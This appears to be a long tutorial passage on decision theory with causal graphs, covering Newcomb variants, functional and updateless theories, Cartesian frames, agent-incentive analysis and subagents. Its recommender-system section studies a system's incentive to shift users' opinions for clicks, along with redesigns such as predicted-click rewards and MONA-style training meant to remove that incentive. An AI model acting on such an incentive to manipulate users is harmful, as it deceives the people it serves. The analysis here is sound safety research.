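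Evidential theorists can answer with the "tickle defence", which supposes that the gene works by producing a craving. Once the agent notices the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, so evidential theory lets her smoke. Neal's version of Newcomb's problem rules out this defence by requiring that nothing the agent knows, including how her deliberations are going, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defends the idea behind the tickle defence with models of how deliberation unfolds, and argues that some ways of deliberating break the correlation between act and state. If he is right, the predictor is not 99% accurate for people who deliberate in those ways, so they don't face Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it.

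### Whether a choice is an intervention

A causal graph of the problem has four arrows:

- Disposition → Choice
- Disposition → Prediction
- Choice → Payoff
- Prediction → Payoff

Disposition stands for whatever inclines the agent towards one box or two, and it has the same place in the graph as the severity of the illness in the clinic example. Conditioning on "one box" makes the one-boxing disposition likely, which makes a full box likely too. The intervention do(Choice = one box) cuts the arrow from Disposition to Choice, so the probability of a full box stays at p.

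Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) argues that much of the dispute is therefore misplaced. Both camps could tell the agent to maximise expected utility conditional on what she does. One camp would condition on the event of her taking one box, the other on an action to bring that event about. In a sentence quoted in Stern's *Decision and Intervention*, Glymour and Meek write that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" but on whether an intervention occurs when someone decides. In the graph, the intervention is an extra node with an arrow into Choice. It resembles Dawid's regime node, except that it needs a probability because the agent conditions on it. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends the proposal to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers.

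Pearl separates acts from actions in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*. An act is behaviour seen from outside. It has causes, so an observer, such as the predictor in Newcomb's problem, can predict it and treat it as evidence. An action is an option as it appears to someone who is still deciding, such as the agent in Newcomb's problem, and Pearl represents it as do(X = x).

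The obvious objection is that do(Choice) treats her choice as uncaused when it does have causes. The predictor's record comes from people who deliberated much as she is doing. Suppose that a share q of their choices were interventions, independent of everything the predictor examined and split evenly between the two options. The predictor would be right about only half of these, so its accuracy could be at most 1 − q/2. An accuracy of 99% means that q is at most 2%.

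Under Glymour and Meek's rule, she would have to be far more confident than that. Suppose she gives probability q to her choice being an intervention, the predictor is 99% accurate otherwise, and she starts out equally likely to take one box or both. Choosing one box rather than both then raises the probability of a full box by 0.98 × (1 − q), which is worth more than $1,000 unless q is above about 0.999.

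*Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, a post on the philosophy site umsu.de, raises further problems for the proposal. In one case, the agent's brain fully determines her choice, and the predictor errs only because its scan of her brain is imperfect. Nothing independent influences her choice, so she has no intervention to condition on, though she still has a decision to make. In another case, there is an independent influence, but it consists of random electrical fluctuations in her muscles. These count as interventions in the technical sense, but she has no control over them.

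The third problem, which the post credits to Stern, concerns an agent who is unsure of the probabilities in her causal model. In a version with the boxes that uses the same numbers, she gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, people intervene to take one box with probability 0.9, and the opaque box is full with probability 0.9. Under the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The intervention and the contents are independent under each hypothesis. But if she intervenes to take one box, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely, and her probability of a full box rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Her uncertainty about the hypotheses therefore makes the intervention correlate with the contents, which is the kind of correlation that intervening was supposed to remove.

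The post's remedy is to return to an older form of causal decision theory, due to the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The agent lists the hypotheses K about how outcomes depend on her acts and weights each by the probability she gives it now, without conditioning on her choice:

value of act a = Σ over K of P(K) U(a, K)

In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty, and the formula favours taking both boxes. This seems the better defence of causal theory, because it doesn't require her choice to be free of causes. One can also read do(Choice = one box) as supposing that she takes one box, rather than as an event with a probability. Stern mentions this reading, which also avoids the question of where interventions come from.

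Whatever interventions are, the graphs help to find previously unnoticed conflicts between the theories. In Stern's example, Muggsy lives on a planet where either of two genes makes people short. Gene 1 also causes lung cancer, and gene 2 also inclines people to smoke. Muggsy knows that he is short, and he would dislike smoking. Suppose that each gene is present in half the population, independently, that people are short only if they have at least one of them, and that 80% of people with gene 2 smoke, compared with 20% of people without it. Among short people, 56% of smokers have gene 1, compared with 83% of non-smokers. Smoking would therefore be evidence that Muggsy lacks gene 1. If he fears cancer enough, evidential theory implies that he should smoke, even though he would dislike it and it would not protect him from cancer. The correlation between smoking and cancer comes from conditioning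 on height, which is a collider, and not from a common cause.

### A node for the rule

"Disposition" is a vague name for a node, and the graph can be used in ways other than intervening on Choice. *Decision theory*, an online post about Pearl's method, points out that someone still has to decide which node to intervene on, and describes at least three plausible answers.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the alternatives precise with mechanism variables. Every ordinary variable in the graph gets one extra parent, its mechanism, whose value fixes how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a weather forecast would include the forecaster's accuracy. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule, which specifies what the agent does for each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem,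 the arrows are

- Rule → Choice
- Rule → Prediction mechanism → Prediction
- Choice → Payoff ← Prediction

The second line replaces the vague disposition. The agent's rule affects how the predictor's guess comes out, and the 99% belongs to that connection.

MacDermott and colleagues use this graph to distinguish three theories by the expected utility each maximises. Obs stands for whatever the agent has observed.

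- evidential: E[U | Choice = d, Obs = o]
- causal: E[U | do(Choice = d), Obs = o]
- functional: E[U | do(Rule = r)]

Functional decision theory is the newest of the three. Its slogan is to choose the way one would like all instances of one's decision function to behave. Intervening on the decision rule changes the payoff through both the choice and the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the rule "take one box" is therefore worth 990,000 and the rule "take both" 11,000. Evidential decision theory gives the same values, but here they are the effects of intervening on the rule.

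The two theories can disagree if the predictor uses ordinary statistics. Suppose it looks only at people's age and birthplace and is right 60% of the time. Evidential theory still favours one box, with an expected payoff of 600,000 against 401,000 for two. But changing the agent's rule would not change where she was born, so there is no arrow from Rule to the prediction mechanism, and a functional theorist takes both boxes, as a causal theorist does. Applying functional theory therefore requires knowing how the predictor works, whereas its accuracy is enough for evidential theory.

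These graphs use the square and diamond nodes of influence diagrams, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that they are not influence diagrams, because their decision nodes have probabilities. An influence diagram does not represent the agent's beliefs about what she will choose, and the theories differ on how to use those beliefs.

One can still draw Newcomb's problem as an influence diagram, but the answer depends on whether the diagram has an arrow from Choice to Prediction. With the arrow and an accuracy of 99%, the best policy is to take one box, and without the arrow it is to take both. The arrow is acceptable if arrows need only represent convenient probabilities, but it is false in a causal influence diagram because changing the choice would not change the prediction.

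### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version, the agent can see whether the second box contains the million before she chooses. The predictor has filled that box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box *if she saw it was full*.

Suppose that she sees the million. Taking one box gives her 1,000,000 and taking both gives her 1,001,000. Evidential theory now agrees with causal theory, because her choice is no longer news about contents that she can see, so both recommend taking both boxes. (MacDermott and colleagues write at one point that a causal theorist should take one box here. This is a slip, since their own analysis and their table of results give two.)

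A functional decision theorist compares whole rules and doesn't condition on what she sees. Each rule specifies one response to a full box and one to an empty box, which makes four possible rules.

| If full, take | If empty, take | Predictor right | Predictor wrong | Expected winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one | both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,010 |
| one | one | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
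| both | both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 11,000 |
| both | one | 0 | 1,001,000 | 10,010 |

The first rule is best, so the functional agent takes only the second box when she sees the million and both boxes when she doesn't. Evidential and causal agents follow the third rule and usually find the second box empty. MacDermott and colleagues note that, before the prediction, these agents would accept a binding commitment to take only the second box whenever it is full, since this would raise their expected winnings from 11,000 to 990,010. The functional agent acts as if she had made that commitment.

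She gives up $1,000 that she can plainly see, for the sake of cases she can see she is not in. A causal theorist can agree that it would be good to be such a person and still deny that taking one box is rational once the million is visible.

This result requires her both to choose a rule instead of an act and to stop conditioning on what she observes. If she chooses a rule but still conditions on seeing the full box, her observation fixes the prediction, so the rule can affect her payoff only through her choice, and taking both boxes is better again. MacDermott and colleagues call theories that meet both requirements "updateless" and apply the idea to evidential and causal theory as well. An updateless evidential theorist conditions on her rule, an updateless causal theorist intervenes on hers, and both take one box in the transparent problem. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov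 Categories* (2023) also has evidential theory recommending one box there, whereas MacDermott and colleagues have the ordinary form of the theory recommending both. The recommendation of evidential theory therefore depends on what the agent conditions on.

The words "upon seeing it full" are also necessary. If the predictor simply predicted her act, she could follow the last rule in the table, taking both boxes when the second is full and one when it is empty. Every prediction would then be wrong, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about her. The graph of this version has a cycle, because the prediction and the choice depend on each other. Some writers ban such rules. MacDermott and colleagues instead make the prediction depend on the decision rule, which removes the cycle and lets the agent use any rule.

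### Playing against a copy

In the problems so far, intervening on the agent's rule changes the prediction because the predictor examined her. The twin prisoner's dilemma has no predictor. Two programs with identical source code each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can affect the other. MacDermott and colleagues rank the outcomes without assigning numbers, so suppose an agent gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

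Evidential theory favours cooperating because the twin will do whatever the agent does, which makes cooperating worth 2 and defecting worth 1. In causal theory, the twin cooperates with some fixed probability p, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, just as taking both boxes was better by 1,000.

For functional theory, the answer depends on what an intervention on the agent's rule would change. A physical intervention would change how the source code compiles on one machine. The twin's rule would stay the same because the twin runs on another machine, and the two rules are correlated only because the code is a common cause of both. An agent who intervenes on her own rule in this sense still defects. A "logical" intervention would change what the code compiles to wherever it runs. The twin's rule would then change along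 with the agent's, so cooperating would be worth 2, compared with 1 for defecting. Functional theory uses the logical reading, so an agent who follows it cooperates.

MacDermott and colleagues sort the possibilities into six theories. An updateful theory evaluates an agent's choice given what she has observed, while an updateless one evaluates her rule for choosing without conditioning on observations.

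| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal, updateful | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Functional, updateful | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional, updateless | one box | one box | cooperate |

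The first two rows show the usual evidential and causal decision theories, and the last shows functional decision theory as originally proposed. The transparent Newcomb problem distinguishes updateful theories from updateless ones, and the twin dilemma distinguishes theories that use physical causation from those that use logical causation.

The theories also differ in how an agent could learn what she needs to know. For evidential theory, she can watch similar agents face the problem and record their choices and winnings. For causal theory, she would need an experiment that assigned choices at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. For functional theory, she would need to know what follows from a logical intervention, which no known experiment would establish. MacDermott and colleagues accept that this is a serious gap and suggest updateless evidential theory as a probable substitute,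 since it needs only observations and agrees with functional theory in all three problems. The two theories seem to disagree only about cases like the gene for smoking, which some philosophers consider badly defined.

Neal's view of very accurate predictors makes Newcomb's problem much more like the twin dilemma. He argues that nobody could achieve near-perfect prediction without simulating the participant's thoughts. If a simulation of a mind is itself conscious, as functionalists about the mind believe, the agent can't tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose that she thinks the two equally likely and wants the real participant to be rich. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her 1,000. Taking one box therefore gains 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 by ordinary causal reasoning.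 Neal concludes that causal theory gives the right answer throughout: both boxes against a statistical predictor and one box against a simulator. This does without logical causation, but only for agents who take seriously the possibility that they are simulations. (If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, he finds that choosing at random can be best.)

### Two frames for the same boxes

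Garrabrant and colleagues use Newcomb's problem to introduce the matrix behind a Cartesian frame. Its columns are the possible contents of the opaque box. Each amount of money below stands for one of the four possible worlds.

| | full | empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **one box** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **both boxes** | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The second row is better in each column, so taking both boxes dominates. No probabilities are necessary.

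The same four worlds fit into another frame, whose columns specify whether the predictor is right.

| | right | wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **one box** | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| **both boxes** | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Neither row dominates here. If the columns have fixed probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the rows have expected values of 990,000 and 11,000, so taking one box is better.

The definitions of control and observation can't distinguish these frames. Each row contains the same two worlds in both frames, so the agent can ensure and prevent the same events. In both, she can observe only the trivial events ∅ and W. The frames differ only in which events are unresponsive to her choice. In the first, the contents of the box stay the same whichever row she picks. In the second, whether the predictor is right stays the same, so a different choice would have gone with different contents.

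Both frames come from translating the graph with mechanism variables in the same way as in the umbrella case. If the decision is the Choice node, the environment consists of her rule and the noise in the prediction. That gives four environments, but they differ only in whether the box is full, so deleting duplicate columns leaves the first frame. If the decision is the Rule node, the environment consists only of the noise in the prediction, and the result is the second frame. The first frame is therefore the causal theorist's, and the second is the functional theorist's.

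An evidential theorist can use either frame because, as Stern notes, conditional expected utility is the same however the states are divided. In the first frame, the theorist gives the "full" column probability 0.99 in the top row and 0.01 in the bottom row, and again gets expected utilities of 990,000 and 11,000.

Causal theory doesn't have this flexibility. If the agent used the columns "right" and "wrong" in the formula of Lewis and Skyrms, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the result would favour taking one box. The causal theorist has to reject those columns because, with the contents already settled, what the agent takes determines whether the predictor was right. This is a reasonable objection, but it relies on causal knowledge that neither table contains. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes the related point that Savage's decision theory cannot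 properly formalise Newcomb's problem, because it requires a probability for each outcome under each act and it is unclear which probabilities would be right.

The dispute is therefore now about which environment to choose. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant says that dividing the world into agent and environment supplies all the counterfactuals, and that the main problem of decision theory is working out how the world depends on one's actions. He adds that the physical boundary around an organism is no longer enough when its environment is predicting it. This seems to favour taking the second frame seriously, in which the agent is a decision rule rather than a body in front of two boxes. But the theory of frames lacks what a causal theorist would say it needs, a test for which division is correct.

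### Seeing what one controls

The table of four rules for the transparent problem is already a frame, with "right" and "wrong" as its columns. If the predictor is perfect, the second column disappears and the top two rows become duplicates. This leaves a frame with three options and one environment:

| | right |
| --- | --- |
| **one if full** | full, takes one |
| **always both** | empty, takes both |
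| **both if full, one if empty** | empty, takes one |

The event "the box is full" is controllable because the first row guarantees it and the other two rule it out. By a theorem, no event is both controllable and observable, so she can't observe it, even though the box is transparent and she is looking at it. To observe it, she would need an option that made the box empty whenever it was full and full whenever it was empty.

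For an agent to observe the box's contents in a frame, her responses to a full box and an empty one must be independent of which she sees. Here, her response to a full box determines whether the box is full. If she sees the million and thinks "I could take both", she is considering a world that is not in the table. A causal theorist will object that nothing stops her from taking both. Someone who accepts the frame has to answer that a person who would take both never sees the million.

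With the 99% predictor, the "wrong" column returns. Every rule then leads to a full box in one column and an empty box in the other, so she loses all control of the contents in the frame's sense, as she did with the meteor. She still can't observe them, because each column contains both full and empty boxes. Yet her choice of rule still moves the probability of a full box from 0.01 to 0.99.

If the columns are instead the contents of the box, the four rules produce a different frame.

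| If full, take | If empty, take | full | empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one | both | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| one | one | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| both | both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |
| both | one | 1,001,000 | 0 |

This frame has the same form as the one for the umbrella carrier who looks outside first. The agent observes whether the box is full but cannot control it, and "always both" is at least as good as every other rule in each column.

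## Choosing what to show a user: incentives and the power to influence

An agent can often influence things that it has no incentive to influence. A website's recommendation system, for instance, may affect its users' opinions, and its designers need to know whether changing those opinions would help the system reach the goal they gave it.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues analyse a system that shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect her opinion, and both the posts and her opinion affect how often she clicks. The designers want clicks but don't want the system to polarise users to get them.

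The original example has no numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that all that matters about the user's reaction is whether the posts engage her. Political posts do so with probability 0.6 and apolitical posts with probability 0.3. Engagement is worth 10 clicks, and apolitical posts bring another 4 whether they engage her or not. The expected numbers of clicks are

- political: 0.6 × 10 = 6
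- apolitical: 0.3 × 10 + 4 = 7

The system does best with apolitical posts. It would still gain if users were more engaged, and the concepts in this case are ways to state that exactly.

### A model with one equation missing

The hybrid model from the first section, in which every variable except the decision has an equation, is called a structural causal influence model. For the posts, the arrows are

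- Mood → Engagement ← Posts
- Engagement → Clicks ← Posts

Mood is an extra chance node that accounts for the different reactions of different users. The equations are

- Mood = eager with probability 0.3, argumentative with probability 0.3, bored with probability 0.4
- Engagement = 1 if the user is eager, or if she is argumentative and the posts are political; otherwise 0
- Clicks = 10 × Engagement, plus 4 if the posts are apolitical

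The policy supplies the missing equation, which is the one for Posts. Posts has no parents here, so the policy is either a fixed or a random choice. Adding "Posts = apolitical" produces an ordinary structural causal model with an expected 7 clicks. The result of an intervention can depend on the policy. For example, do(Engagement = 1) leads to 14 clicks under "Posts = apolitical" and 10 under "Posts = political".

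### Four questions about a variable

Everitt and colleagues define four properties that a variable X can have in a model with one decision, and give a test for each that uses only the graph. Two of the tests use a reduced graph, which leaves out every information link that fails the test for value of information.

| Property | Definition | Graph test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of information | The best expected utility is higher with an information link from X to the decision than without it | With the link added, the decision and its other parents don't d-separate X from all the utility nodes downstream of the decision |
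| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision for some setting of the noise | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The best expected utility is higher if the agent can also choose the equation for X | The reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X took the value that another decision would have given it, while the decision itself stayed the same | The graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node |

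Mood has value of information. If the system could observe it, it would show political posts to argumentative users and apolitical posts to everyone else, for an expected 0.3 × 14 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8 clicks, 1.8 more than before. Every optimal policy would then respond to Mood. Without an information link from Mood to the system's choice, there is no response incentive, because the choice cannot depend on Mood.

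The value of controlling Mood is larger. A system that could make every user eager would get 14 clicks from each, a gain of 7. But the system can't influence Mood, so it has no instrumental control incentive on it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced this narrower concept because the older standard ignores whether a system can influence the variable. By that standard, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

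Value of information and response incentives can also come apart. In a second example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. The arrows into the grade are

Race → High school → Education → Grade

Every optimal predictor uses the high school, which depends on race, so there is a response incentive on race. But race has no value of information, because it adds no information about the grade once the school is known. Gender is unrelated to the grade in this model, so the reduced graph omits the link from gender.

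A decision is counterfactually unfair to someone if it would have been different had a sensitive attribute of theirs, such as race, been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on it. Removing high school from the predictor's inputs removes the response incentive on race. However, race then has value of information, so the predictor would use any new input that correlated with race.

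### What a graph can establish

A graph test is sound if, whenever a graph fails it, no model with that graph has the property. It is complete if, whenever a graph passes it, at least one model with that graph has the property. Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete, so nobody can improve on them without information about the equations.

To prove soundness for instrumental control, suppose first that no directed path runs from the decision to X. Then X has the same value whatever the decision is, so giving it the value that another decision would have produced changes nothing. If instead no directed path runs from X to a utility node, changing X can't affect utility.

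To prove completeness, take any graph with a path from the decision through X to a utility node. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1. If X instead had the value it would have had under decision 0, every later variable on the path would also be 0, and utility would fall from 1 to 0. This model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on X.

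Completeness is harder to prove for value of information. If X isn't d-separated from utility, the two are dependent in some model, but the dependence may be of no use to the agent. The proof builds a game in which the agent has to match a coin toss and can work out the result only by observing X. Observing X therefore raises the agent's probability of winning from one half to 1.

Passing any of these tests shows only that an incentive is possible, so the tests are better at ruling incentives out than at establishing them. Suppose political posts engaged only eager users, as apolitical posts do. The graph could stay the same, but there would be no instrumental control incentive on engagement, because both kinds of post would affect it equally. If a cautious modeller includes every arrow that might exist, the tests will rule out very little. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the tests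 can't compare the strength of different incentives, that they require the causal relationships to be known, and that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in diagrams.

The modeller must also decide where to put the utility nodes. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that starts from a causal graph and a way of dividing total value among its variables. The algorithm creates a utility node for each variable that contributes value of its own, and draws arrows to it from that variable and the variable's direct effects. Other variables get no utility node, but may still matter through what they cause.

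### Ten clicks instead of seven

Let D be the decision, U the total utility, and pa the values of whatever the agent observes. X_d is the value X would take under do(D = d), and U_{X_d} is the utility if X has that value but D stays as the policy sets it. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E[U | pa]

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* requires this to hold for at least one alternative d and one set of observations with positive probability. A difference in either direction counts.

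In the example, the only optimal policy is to show apolitical posts, and d is "political". We keep the apolitical posts but give each user the engagement that political posts would have produced. The expected number of clicks is

0.6 × 10 + 4 = 10

This differs from 7, so there is an instrumental control incentive on engagement. No available option achieves 10, because the system can't both show apolitical posts and get the reaction to political ones.

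The quantity is a nested counterfactual because it sets one variable to the value it would have had in a different situation. In this example, an experiment could still measure its average by showing apolitical posts and engaging a random 60% of users by some other means. The average therefore doesn't depend on which users respond to which posts. If some users responded only to apolitical posts, the average would still be 10, provided the overall probabilities stayed at 0.6 and 0.3.

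An incentive on engagement doesn't mean the system will pursue engagement. Here, the best policy is to show apolitical posts, even though they engage fewer people. Political posts would bring 3 more clicks through engagement but lose the 4 that apolitical posts add. Everitt and colleagues mention a stricter notion, intention, which covers only the variables that determine what an optimal policy does. They consider it more refined but not yet properly formalised.

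If the system can see each user's mood, the incentive on engagement applies only to users whom the system can sway. Eager users are engaged and bored users are not, whichever posts they see, so the incentive doesn't apply to them. The system shows argumentative users political posts and gets 10 clicks from each. If it showed them the same posts but their engagement were what apolitical posts would have produced, it would get none.

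### The same choice as a frame

Without a link from Mood, the system's Cartesian frame has two rows and three columns. Each possible world also includes the posts and the user's mood.

| | eager | argumentative | bored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **political** | engaged | engaged | not engaged |
| **apolitical** | engaged | not engaged | not engaged |

Like the doctor, the system affects engagement but doesn't control it, because each row contains both outcomes. Assuming that the user is argumentative would delete the other two columns and give the system control.

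The frame has no utilities, so it can't represent what the system would gain by changing. We can add them by replacing each world with its number of clicks, which gives the rows (10, 10, 0) and (14, 4, 4). Weighted by the probabilities of the moods, these rows average 6 and 7 clicks. To calculate the 10 clicks, we need a third row, (14, 14, 4), which combines apolitical posts with the reaction to political ones. No option produces that row, and we have to know that engagement causes clicks to construct it.

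An agent may also control something it has no reason to change. Suppose a red banner always appears above political posts and a green one above apolitical posts. The system controls the banner's colour, but if users ignore the banner, no arrow runs from it to Clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

Now suppose the 4 extra clicks come from users who like green banners. If apolitical posts appeared with the banner that political posts would have had, they would get 3 clicks instead of 7, so there is an incentive on the banner. Yet the frame is the same in both cases, even with utilities and probabilities attached, because no option separates the banner from the posts. The umbrella example with the button had the same problem.

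Influence diagrams don't automatically avoid it. Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of a situation in which X really affects utility:

- D → X → U
- X ← D → U

The two diagrams can fit the same probabilities under every policy, and both are in Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form. But only the first, which has the arrow from X to U, gives the right result for instrumental control and value of control. All the notions in the table except value of information therefore need a diagram whose arrows are all causal. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

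### Rewarding predicted clicks

The path test suggests how to redesign the system. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. This removes the arrow from her changed opinion to the reward. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, and so a reason to show content she would like.

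In the numerical example, suppose the predictor assumes that 30% of users are engaged whatever they see. It then predicts 3 clicks for political posts and 7 for apolitical ones, and the system makes the same choice as before. But if apolitical posts added 2 clicks instead of 4, the two designs would lead to different choices.

| | Real clicks | Predicted clicks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| political | 6 | 3 |
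| apolitical | 5 | 5 |

A system with the original reward would show political posts, and the redesigned one would show apolitical posts. The designers would lose one real click per user in exchange for removing the incentive.

The redesign fails if the predictions reflect changes that earlier posts made to the user's opinions. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Even with a perfect predictor, the redesigned system could still change opinions as a side effect, because an instrumental control incentive covers only influence that affects the reward.

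### Several decisions

Real recommendation systems choose posts many times, and a later choice can make up for information the system lacked when it made an earlier one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test for value of information to soluble diagrams with more than one decision. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each doesn't depend on the rules for the earlier ones. No-forgetting guarantees solubility, but some diagrams are soluble even though the agent forgets things.

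The test removes useless information links one at a time. Removing one can make another useless, so the test repeats until no useless links remain. The order of removal doesn't affect the result. Earlier researchers had shown that the removed links have no value. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that every remaining link from a chance node has positive value in some model.

The coin-matching game from the single-decision proof isn't enough here. Suppose a program makes one decision in the morning and one in the evening, and gets a point if the evening decision matches a coin toss. If it sees the toss in the evening, seeing it in the morning too doesn't help it score.

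The proof therefore makes the game harder by adding two hidden coins, numbered 0 and 1. The morning decision selects which one the program will see in the evening. In the evening, the program names one hidden coin by number and states how it landed. It gets one point if the statement is correct and another if the number matches the first toss, with heads counting as 1. If the program sees the first toss before the morning decision, it can select the matching coin and be certain of scoring 2. Without that information, it selects the matching coin only half the time. The rest of the time, it can name the matching coin without having seen it and guess how it landed, which is worth 1.5 points on average. Its best expected score is then 1.75.

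The theorem doesn't cover links from earlier decisions. If an earlier decision didn't depend on any observation, the agent can fix it in advance and doesn't need to observe it later, even though the link may pass the test.

An earlier decision can be worth seeing when it carries information, as the office's signal to the rig did. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives a minimal example. The first decision-maker sees a coin toss, the second sees only the first one's decision, and they get a point if the second decision matches the toss. They always get the point if the first decision copies the toss and the second copies the first. If the second decision-maker couldn't see the first decision, they would get the point half the time, so the link between the decisions is worth 0.5. No earlier test could settle whether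 a link in this graph might have value.

In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a sound test for diagrams that aren't soluble. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary, in the sense that if the condition fails for every observation in a graph, and the graph passes two basic checks, then each observation has value in some model. It is still not known whether the whole test is complete.

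van Merwijk and colleagues left instrumental control and response incentives in problems with several decisions to future work. One can still apply the single-decision test to each action separately, as *MONA* (2025) does to compare two ways of training an agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each action is trained on all the rewards that follow it, so there is an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward. Under the alternative, training uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action, and the incentive covers the immediate state but no later ones. A recommendation system trained this way would have no incentive to shape tomorrow's opinions for the sake of tomorrow's clicks. It could still have one to change the user's opinion today, if that affected today's clicks.

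## Two keys to a vault: teams, members and commitments

A bank vault opens only if two employees, Ana and Ben, both turn their keys. Neither can see what the other is doing. We can correctly describe them as two agents or as a single team. Cartesian frames are good for relating the two descriptions, while diagrams with several agents are better for predicting what Ana and Ben will do.

### The team and its members

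There are four possible worlds: Ana and Ben both turn their keys (and the vault opens), only Ana does, only Ben does, or neither does. The team can pick any of these, so its frame has four rows and one column. The team controls whether the vault opens, because one row guarantees that it opens and the other three rule that out.

In Ana's frame, Ben's choice belongs to the environment.

| | Ben turns | Ben holds |
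| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana turns** | both turn | only Ana turns |
| **Ana holds** | only Ben turns | neither turns |

The vault opens only in the top left world. No row contains just that world, so Ana can't ensure that it opens, but she can prevent it from opening by choosing the bottom row. Ben's frame is the transpose of hers, so he too can prevent the vault from opening but can't ensure that it opens.

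Garrabrant and colleagues call the step from the team's frame to Ana's "externalizing", the operation that put the wildcatter's earlier decisions into her environment. Here it does the same with a colleague. A frame C is a multiplicative subagent of a frame D if, ignoring duplicate rows and columns, there are sets X, Y and Z and a function from triples (x, y, z) to possible worlds such that

- C has options X and environments Y × Z
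- D has options X × Y and environments Z.

Here, X contains Ana's choices and Y contains Ben's. Z has only one element because nothing outside the team matters. If the lock could jam, Z would have two elements and both frames would have twice as many columns. The name "multiplicative" comes from the team's options, which are all the pairs of one choice by Ana and one by Ben.

The definition also covers the case where Ana sees Ben's key before she acts. She then has four options, like the umbrella carrier who looked outside first. She can now make sure the keys match, but she still can't ensure that the vault opens.

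An agent can also become smaller by committing, which means giving up some of its options. If the team commits to Ana turning her key, it keeps only two of its four rows, "both turn" and "only Ana turns". C is an additive subagent of D if the two have the same environments and C's options are a subset of D's, again ignoring duplicates. Adding the missing options to C restores D.

Garrabrant's *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020) compares a multiplicative subagent to a football player in a team, and describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative ones as having less refined options. Ana's option "turn" is less refined than any of the team's, because it doesn't determine whether the team opens the vault.

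### Splitting any subagent in two steps

Suppose the team has a fifth option, to hire someone to drill through the door. Ana is still a subagent of this team, but not an additive one, because her frame has two different columns and the team's has one. She isn't a multiplicative subagent either, because no combination of her choice and Ben's leads to drilling.

The general definition of a subagent covers this case. C is a subagent of D if C's agent and some further environment together select one of D's options. More exactly, there must be a frame Z that has D's options in place of possible worlds, such that substituting Z for D's agent gives C, ignoring duplicates. For the vault, Z is a two-by-two table whose entries are four of the team's five options.

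The decomposition theorem states that C₀ is a subagent of C₁ exactly when there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂, and C₂ is an additive subagent of C₁. C₂ is formed by deleting the rows of C₁ that do not appear in Z, which is a commitment. The smaller agent and its environment can together select any remaining row, so going from C₂ to C₀ only requires externalizing. In the example, the team first rules out drilling and then treats Ben's key as part of the environment. The converse holds because additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and a subagent of a subagent is a subagent of the whole.

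This last property lets one describe organisations in layers. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a personal assistant might be a subagent of a company's sales department, and therefore of the company, but not of its finance department.

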